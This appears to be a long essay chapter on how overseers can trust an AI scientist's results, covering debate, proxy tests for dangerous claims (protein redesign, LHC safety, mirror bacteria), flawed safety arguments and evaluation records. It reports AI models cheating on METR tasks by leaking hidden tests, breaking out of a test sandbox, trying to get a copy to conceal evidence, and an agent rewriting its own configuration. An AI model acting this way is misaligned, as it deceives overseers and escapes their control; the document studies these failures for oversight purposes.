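*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the mistake to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then has to choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, she can't reliably beat Bob's estimates.

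They prove that an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to the opponent's, under conditions that include these:

- A true claim has a *stable* argument, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.
- The judge is right about the smallest claims, where the debate ends.
- Training has actually produced debaters that play the game close to optimally.

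Stability is a demanding condition. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps all being right, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. An ordinary long proof seems to have this structure, since one wrong step can ruin it. A conclusion is more likely to be stable if many separate lines of evidence support it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a question that a logical circuit with $s$ components can answer, the judge has to read at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits. For a circuit with a trillion components, that is no more than 43 bits. But the bound covers only the judge's reading. The debaters still have to be able to find the right moves, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

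Debate might not have settled the abc dispute, even though the final claim is in familiar terms. The two sides disagreed about whether certain objects could be treated as the same, and the judge would eventually have had to rule on that in terms she understood. Without exact definitions, the debate could have ended at a smaller claim that was just as disputed as the original.

Empirical claims raise a further difficulty, because these theorems assume that a computation determines the answer and that the judge can check the last small claim directly. Whether ART edits genes is a fact about molecules, which calculation from agreed definitions can't establish. The last small claim might be that a particular enzyme was active in a particular tube. Somebody has to measure that, and the measurement may be wrong.

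Earlier work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras lets the computation consult an outside source, such as human judgment. A laboratory could be that source, and debate might then help an overseer choose which of a thousand possible experiments to run. The guarantee would still require reliable laboratory results and at least one experiment on the list that could reveal the mistake. Competition gives each debater a reason to expose what the other has hidden, but it can't make them reveal what the enzyme does if neither of them knows.

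## What can be done when the test itself would be dangerous?

An overseer can usually find out what an enzyme does by having a laboratory test it. But some claims are about harm, such as a claim that a redesigned toxin is still poisonous or that a new kind of bacterium would spread out of control. The most direct test of such a claim would create the hazard it describes.

Researchers can sometimes use a *proxy test*, in which they test a safe or cheap stand-in and treat the outcome as evidence about the thing they can't test. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

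### Redesigned proteins that nobody made

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch sequences that code for toxins and other dangerous proteins. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could rewrite such proteins on a computer in ways the software might miss. They did not make any of the proteins, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* argues that the risk appears only once somebody makes them. The study was therefore safe, but it left open whether the rewritten proteins would work. This matters because a sequence that gets past the software is of little use to an attacker if its protein does nothing.

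In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. They found that a rewritten protein could have nearly the same predicted shape as the original but no longer function. They concluded that current tools could not reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening.

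Each study relies on a different stand-in. On the computer, a similar predicted shape stood in for activity. In the laboratory, harmless proteins stood in for dangerous ones. The laboratory work tested the first substitution directly and showed that it is unreliable, at least for these proteins. It could not test the second, which needs an argument:

1. The tools can't reliably keep the harmless proteins active.
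2. The dangerous proteins are no easier to rewrite than the harmless ones.
3. Therefore the tools can't reliably keep the dangerous proteins active either.

The experiment supports only the first premise. There is some reason to believe the second, because a protein's toxicity to people has no obvious effect on how hard it is to rewrite. But the harmless and dangerous proteins could differ in other ways. According to the review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, these tools' training data favour well-studied organisms and easily tested proteins, so the tools generalise less well to other families. If the harmless proteins come from well-studied families and the dangerous ones don't, the tools should do even worse on the dangerous ones, and the conclusion still holds. If it is the other way round, the experiment may understate the danger.

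Researchers can strengthen the second premise by using many varied stand-ins, or by choosing ones that should be easier to rewrite than the dangerous proteins. A tool that fails on these easier proteins will probably also fail on the dangerous ones.

The conclusion is also about reliability, and an unreliable tool can still be unsafe. If each rewritten protein had only a 1% chance of working, a batch of 100 would contain at least one working protein about 63% of the time. Finding it would still require testing the proteins, which Ikonomova and colleagues report takes a lot of time, skill and money. This gives some protection, though less against a well-funded group.

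The result may also be out of date, since the study's preprint limits the conclusion to common tools in use in early 2024. Claude's binders show that AI systems can now design proteins that work in the laboratory. Making a protein that sticks to a target is a different task from rewriting one so that it keeps its original function, but a failure in 2024 is weak evidence about what the newest tools can do.

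### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

In some cases, the dangerous experiment has already happened in nature. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked a group of physicists to review the risk. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relies mainly on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some of them hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce.

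About $5\times10^{-14}$ such particles strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of about $5\times10^{18}$ square centimetres and is about $1.4\times10^{17}$ seconds old, so the total is about

$$5\times10^{-14}\times5\times10^{18}\times1.4\times10^{17}\approx3.5\times10^{22}.$$

Each of the LHC's two largest detectors expected about $10^{17}$ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth without destroying it. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a separate figure of $6\times10^{22}$ collisions. The two calculations differ by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the margin is so large.

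But cosmic rays hitting the Earth are an imperfect stand-in for the LHC's collisions. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the planet. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth would stop an electrically charged black hole in either case, but it might not stop a fast neutral one.

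Ellis and colleagues answer this by using white dwarfs and neutron stars as the stand-in instead. These stars are so dense that they would stop even neutral black holes, and cosmic rays have been hitting them for a very long time. If such black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago. Like a protein that is easy to rewrite, a dense star is a useful stand-in because the danger should show up there first.

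*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, points out that CERN's previous safety report, from 2003, relied on a different argument, that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. Physicists widely expect this but have never observed it. The critique also notes that the argument from dense stars depends on eight particular white dwarfs, and objects that a CERN committee nevertheless called the 2008 report "proof". That word was too strong, but the 2008 report kept the evaporation argument and added to it, so the change of emphasis strengthened CERN's case.

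### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a very good safety report can't justify a very small probability by itself. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report estimates $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overseer needs $P(X)$, which is

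$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid\neg A).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Then

$$P(X)=0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering that estimate barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the LHC report, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Replacing $10^{-9}$ with a number that small lowers the total by only about 0.1%.

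The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also describe a flaw that others found in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American accelerator. Its safety analysis put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival. Even if planets were often destroyed this way, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had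 survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. RHIC was probably safe all along, but its safety case had been weaker than its operators thought.

The hardest number to estimate is $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate how low it must be for the LHC under an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that limit requires $P(X)$ to be below about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. If the argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, $P(X\mid\neg A)$ must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be treated as final.

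I think they were right to ask for the argument, but I also think 0.15% is a less bold claim than it sounds. A mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. Someone who found a mistake in the white dwarf calculation would still have no particular reason to expect black holes that are stable, neutral and able to consume the Earth quickly, since that would require several departures from known physics at once. When an argument fails, the overseer is left with roughly the risk estimate she would have had without it, which can differ enormously from one experiment to another.

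The formula also suggests looking for a second, independent argument. If that argument also has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Assuming the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, the risk from flaws falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$. The LHC case also uses more than one argument. If black holes don't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, where cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they are also neutral, the evidence from dense stars still limits how dangerous they could be. But these arguments share some physics and some authors, so multiplying their error rates could understate the risk. The same caution applied to AI checkers that all miss the same mistake.

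One objection is that this reasoning would prohibit almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry under the name "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would. That reply works for pencils, but for stranger experiments somebody has to judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to worry about, and that judgment can't be derived from the formula.

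An AI system could easily write a long safety case that ends with a tiny estimated probability of harm. The overseer should ask how often the system's arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. She will rarely have enough past cases to show that the error rate is anywhere near as low as one in a million.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once. So, unlike with cosmic rays, nobody can point to billions of years in which mirror bacteria did no harm.

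Scientists once saw mirror life as attractive and probably safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes an early proposal that it would be self-contained because it would hardly interact with ordinary life. In December 2024, a group of scientists argued in *Science* that this isolation could make it dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of these scientists had previously regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal.

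Their case is an extrapolation. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the accompanying technical report uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times, and that nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or whether people could contain it. The Straits Times says that some risks, such as deadly infections in many species, can't be confirmed without creating the organism.

Researchers can test parts of the case safely, though. Chemistry works almost exactly the same way in a mirror, so to learn whether an ordinary antibiotic would kill a mirror bacterium, they can give the mirror-image antibiotic to the ordinary bacterium, with everything else in the dish reversed too. The result should be the same. This is an unusually good proxy test because it relies on a well-tested symmetry of physics. Researchers can also use simulations. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate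 Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics bind less well to simulated mirror versions of their usual targets.

The symmetry doesn't help with the most important question, which is how a person's immune system would respond to mirror bacteria. The mirror image of that infection is a mirror-image person infected with ordinary bacteria, and nobody can test that either. Researchers can expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, but then they have to infer from those results how a whole immune system would respond to a living, multiplying organism.

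### What has been decided about mirror life

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", according to Think Global Health. Researchers would have to demonstrate this without the most direct test, which is creating mirror life. They might still succeed, for example if experiments with mirror molecules revealed a strong immune defence that the 2024 authors had overlooked.

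In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a precautionary global moratorium. The United States Government (2026) went further in July and barred federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms. Its policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern" takes part. It also does not ban privately funded research, and such a ban would require further legal action.

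There is still no binding global ban on making mirror organisms. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be trying to make one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November, said scientists might be able to do so within 10 to 30 years. Dario Amodei argued in January that AI could shorten this timeline.

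People disagree most about how early to stop. Mirror molecules are useful partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and a ban on all of them would rule out possible medicines. WHO (2026) reports that some scientists would stop before building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, but others haven't accepted that limit.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the options by what an overseer could learn and what a mistake would cost.

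| Option | What it can establish | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test a stand-in | How similar but safe cases behave | She ignores a real danger, or guards against one that doesn't exist |
| Simulate or calculate | What follows if the theory, model and arithmetic are good enough | The same, and the error may stay hidden for years |
| Use natural evidence | That similar events have not caused visible harm | The same, if the natural events differ in a way that matters |
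| Test the real thing in contained stages | How the real thing behaves on a small scale | An accident, possibly an irreversible one |
| Leave the claim untested | Nothing about whether it is true | She loses the benefits of knowing, or prepares for the wrong danger |

Testing in contained stages provides the most direct evidence, and it works well when harm builds up slowly enough for people to notice it and stop. It also helped with the LHC, because measurements at RHIC, an earlier collider, suggested that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to produce *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that some people feared could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter.

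Mirror bacteria fit this approach badly. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report warning that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Someone could propose a mirror bacterium that survives only on a nutrient the laboratory supplies, and claim a one-in-a-billion risk of escape and disaster. But experts have already had to abandon one argument that mirror life would contain itself. If we allow a 10% chance that the new argument is flawed and a 10% chance of disaster if it is, the risk is about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the 2024 authors opposed making mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", as ZME Science quotes them.

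The argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous could also be flawed, and the real risk could be lower than feared. This matters less to the decision, because making a mirror bacterium seems to offer little practical benefit, so the world would give up very little by heeding a mistaken warning.

An overseer can also act on an untested claim when the precaution has little downside. Developers have already reduced the weakness that Wittmann and colleagues found in the screening software, although nobody has shown that the rewritten dangerous proteins would work. If those proteins don't work, the developers will have wasted some effort, and the software may raise a few more false alarms.

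Leaving a claim untested does much more harm when the answer would help people defend themselves. The American policy that covers mirror organisms also ends federal funding for other research that makes biological agents more dangerous. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that limiting carefully regulated work of this kind could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

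## What do checked results say about the system that produced them?

Each test discussed so far, safe or dangerous, checks one claim. But an overseer who keeps using an AI system must also decide what to let it do next, such as order its own materials or publish without review. To decide, she needs assurance about how the system will behave on tasks nobody has checked yet. A long record of correct results might seem to provide that assurance.

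### What a clean record can show

In the best case, the inference is ordinary statistics. Suppose an overseer has checked $n$ outputs and found nothing wrong. If the system produces bad outputs with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which is below 5% if $p$ is greater than about $3/n$. After 300 clean outputs, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the system's outputs are bad. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million.

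This calculation assumes that any harm would show up in the output and that the check would catch it. It also assumes that later tasks will resemble the earlier ones and that the 300 outputs are a fair sample, which they aren't if a company has published only its successes.

### Correct results can do harm

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two methods of protecting data. One of them, HAWK, is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. HAWK is a candidate in a US government competition for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Claude found and verified an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, the attack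 cut the expected computation needed to recover a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

The other attack was on AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened from its usual ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but still far beyond what anyone could carry out.

Neither result affects any system in use, and the competition exists partly to expose weaknesses before anyone deploys a scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave US government and industry partners advance copies. But if websites had already depended on HAWK, the same mathematics could have helped criminals. Testing whether the attack works would produce the same result whether or not anyone relied on HAWK. A successful test also makes an attack more useful to criminals, because they then know it works.

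The HAWK attack is easy to check because it runs from start to finish on a computer. The checker picks a random key and sees whether the program recovers it. The program is therefore a certificate for the claim, but publishing it also reveals the attack. The finder can avoid this by recovering keys that other people choose, without revealing the method.

Nobody can do this with the AES attack, because running it would take too much computation. Claude took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers who were not cryptographers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If a result like this endangered a system in use, the overseer would want many experts to check it but very few people to know about it. Anthropic suggests that researchers consider now how to react to such a discovery.

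### Harm before there is a result

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Grading the models' answers more carefully could not have prevented this, because the harm occurred before the answers were graded.

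To prevent such harm, an overseer has to control the work itself. She can limit what the system can access, record what it does, and keep a reliable way to stop it. A program that searches for proofs on a computer with no network connection has few ways to hurt anyone, but an agent that can send messages, buy chemicals or run laboratory equipment has many.

### When a system cheats on the test

A system can also pass a check without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol.

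The measure it used is the *50% time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For most of its software tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and records how long they take. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, we can write the system's estimated chance of success as

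$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work for two hours on its own.

METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

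| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

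The lowest figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating. The automatic score doesn't reveal cheating, since an attempt that cheats successfully gets full marks.

Even occasional cheating matters a great deal on hard tasks. Suppose that a system cheats in 10% of its attempts, always successfully, and otherwise solves the task with probability $s$. The share of its passes that come from cheating is

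$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9s}.$$

This is about 18% if $s$ is 50%, but about 85% if $s$ is 2%. As in the contamination trap, the overseer can trust a pass least on the problems where she most wants help.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* links cheating to a common training method that rewards models for results a program can check. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety says in the article that models may also learn to evade whatever is monitoring them.

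How often models cheat depends on the test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating, the best result IT Brew reports. An overseer therefore can't use the rate from either test as the rate at which a system will cheat on her own tasks.

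A low rate of misbehavior is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

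If open misbehaviour is reassuring and its absence may be worrying, the rate of misbehaviour alone can't provide much assurance. It would help to test the monitoring separately, for example by training a model to cheat in secret and checking whether the monitoring detects it. METR says ruling out evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems. It saw GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

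### Tasks that had no check

A system's record of passed checks includes only tasks that somebody could check. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

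Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and so make AI systems look more capable than they are. The two agents that tried to repeat unpublished AI research fit this pattern, since their engineering was much better than their judgment. Hundreds of correct proofs would be good evidence that a system can prove theorems, but little evidence that it can choose a sensible experiment.

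### Controlling a system built to surprise

An open-ended system is meant to keep producing new things, so the overseer should expect its future outputs to differ from past ones. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control such creativity predictably. Designers of ordinary AI systems usually train a model to meet a stated objective, whereas the designer of an open-ended system sets up incentives and an environment and sees what emerges, much as a regulator does with an economy. Evolution shows how loose this kind of control can be, since selection for survival and reproduction produced people who use birth control.

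Ecoffet and colleagues describe both successes and failures in people's attempts to steer living things. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the intended problem.

They suggest measuring predictability by running an open-ended system for a while, copying it, and continuing each copy with different random choices. If the copies produce similar things, an overseer can at least predict the general kind of outcome. They also ask how a search can find good results without ever trying a catastrophic one, such as a robot controller that damages the robot. Checking the finished result is too late if trying a candidate causes the accident. They make few confident recommendations because researchers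 had hardly studied the problem.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, hold that unpredictability undermines any attempt to assess such a system's safety in advance. Let $M_t$ be the observer's predictive model at time $t$, based on all the outputs so far. The estimated risk of a future output $X$ is the harm she expects from it,

$$R_t(X)=\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}(X)\mid M_t].$$

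An evaluator may certify the system because an upcoming output's risk is below her limit $\epsilon$, even though a later output's risk is above it. Sheth and colleagues conclude that one round of testing before release isn't enough and that assessment has to continue while the system runs.

In this formula, the observer can already estimate at time $t$ that the later output is too risky. It would be worse if she estimated the risk as low because she did not foresee that output. She could not discover this mistake by calculating anything from $M_t$.

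The argument also needs the premise that if nobody can predict an output, nobody can predict whether it will be harmful. That isn't always true. Nobody knew what the arrangement of 604 spheres would look like, but anyone could predict that a list of coordinates in 11 dimensions wouldn't hurt people. Sheth and colleagues' example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, some of which could enable dangerous biological agents. The premise is plausible for that system, which makes their conclusion much stronger.

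A system may also change so much that its record describes an earlier version. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. An overseer can prevent this problem by not letting a system change itself between assessments. Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much each output may differ from previous ones. This would give people time to understand the outputs, but it would sacrifice some of the novelty the system was built to produce.

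Hughes and colleagues see opportunities for safety measures wherever knowledge passes between people and AI systems. For example, developers could prefer designs that explain their results, and a system could alert people to unexpected and important findings. Hughes and colleagues also point out that a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't learn from its outputs. Developers therefore have a reason besides safety to keep the outputs understandable.

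They also accept that some problems may be impossible to foresee, and want safety measures that adapt as problems appear. This is reasonable if people can recover from the first failure, but they might not recover from the release of a mirror bacterium. Sheth and colleagues want risks identified before large-scale deployment but don't call for broad limits on development. The practical disagreement is probably about how much assurance people need before they start, which depends on how bad the first failure could be.

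### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to check every output for safety as well as correctness. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* provides a proof that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

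Suppose an AI system designs a process for a chemical reactor. The world model would include equations for heat and pressure. The specification might require that the chance of the reactor exceeding 200°C be below one in a million. Engineers would use the design only if it came with a proof that it met this requirement. They would not have to trust the system that produced it, just as nobody has to trust a model that writes a Lean proof. It also would not matter if the design looked nothing like earlier ones, because it would need its own proof.

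The main objection is that the proof covers only a model of the reactor. Andrew Dickson made this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and doubted that people can model the most important threats well enough. If the equations leave out a side reaction, the reactor can explode even if the proof is flawless. Discoveries make this problem worse, because a new result may concern exactly what the model leaves out. Ord and colleagues' point about safety reports also applies here, because the chance that the model is wrong may be far greater than the tiny risk stated in the proof.

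Many kinds of harm are also hard to specify. A temperature limit is easy to write down, but whether a result could help someone break into a computer depends on who reads it and which systems they can reach. Finding the proofs could be so slow and expensive that companies would skip them to keep up with competitors. A verifier that checks only finished outputs would miss harm done during the research.

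Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world. How detailed the model must be depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The verifier can also reject anything it can't prove safe. This makes the proposal fairly promising for reactors, software and other things engineers already know how to model. In less familiar areas, a verifier this strict would probably reject many of the discoveries people most want.

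### Which uses need more than a checked result?

Checking results is enough if the check covers everything that matters for an output's use, nobody acts on the output before it passes, and the system can do little harm while it works. The table applies these conditions to six uses of an AI scientist.

| Use | Is a check of the result enough? | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem on an isolated computer | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Nothing more, if she needs only the theorem |
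| Designing a protein that nobody uses until a laboratory has tested it | Mostly | Screening for hazards before anyone makes it |
| Looking for weaknesses in ciphers or software | No | Secure storage and a plan for disclosure |
| Running experiments or using the internet | No | Limited access, monitoring and a way to stop the system |
| Choosing research directions or reviewing other work | No | Tests on cases with known answers, and people who can judge the rest |
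| Changing its own instructions or training its successor | No | A new assessment after each change |

An overseer who checks a proof can accept it even from a system she knows to be dishonest. But the system's honesty matters once someone uses an output without checking it, for example because the last 300 were fine.

An overseer who can't check everything can check a random sample. If she tests a tenth of the outputs, chosen at random after the system has finished them, the results are fair evidence about the rest. They still won't reveal harms that the test doesn't measure, and a low average rate of bad outputs may not be safe enough if a single one could be disastrous. If she instead chooses which tasks to monitor in advance, the system must not be able to tell which ones they are. That may be difficult, because METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.
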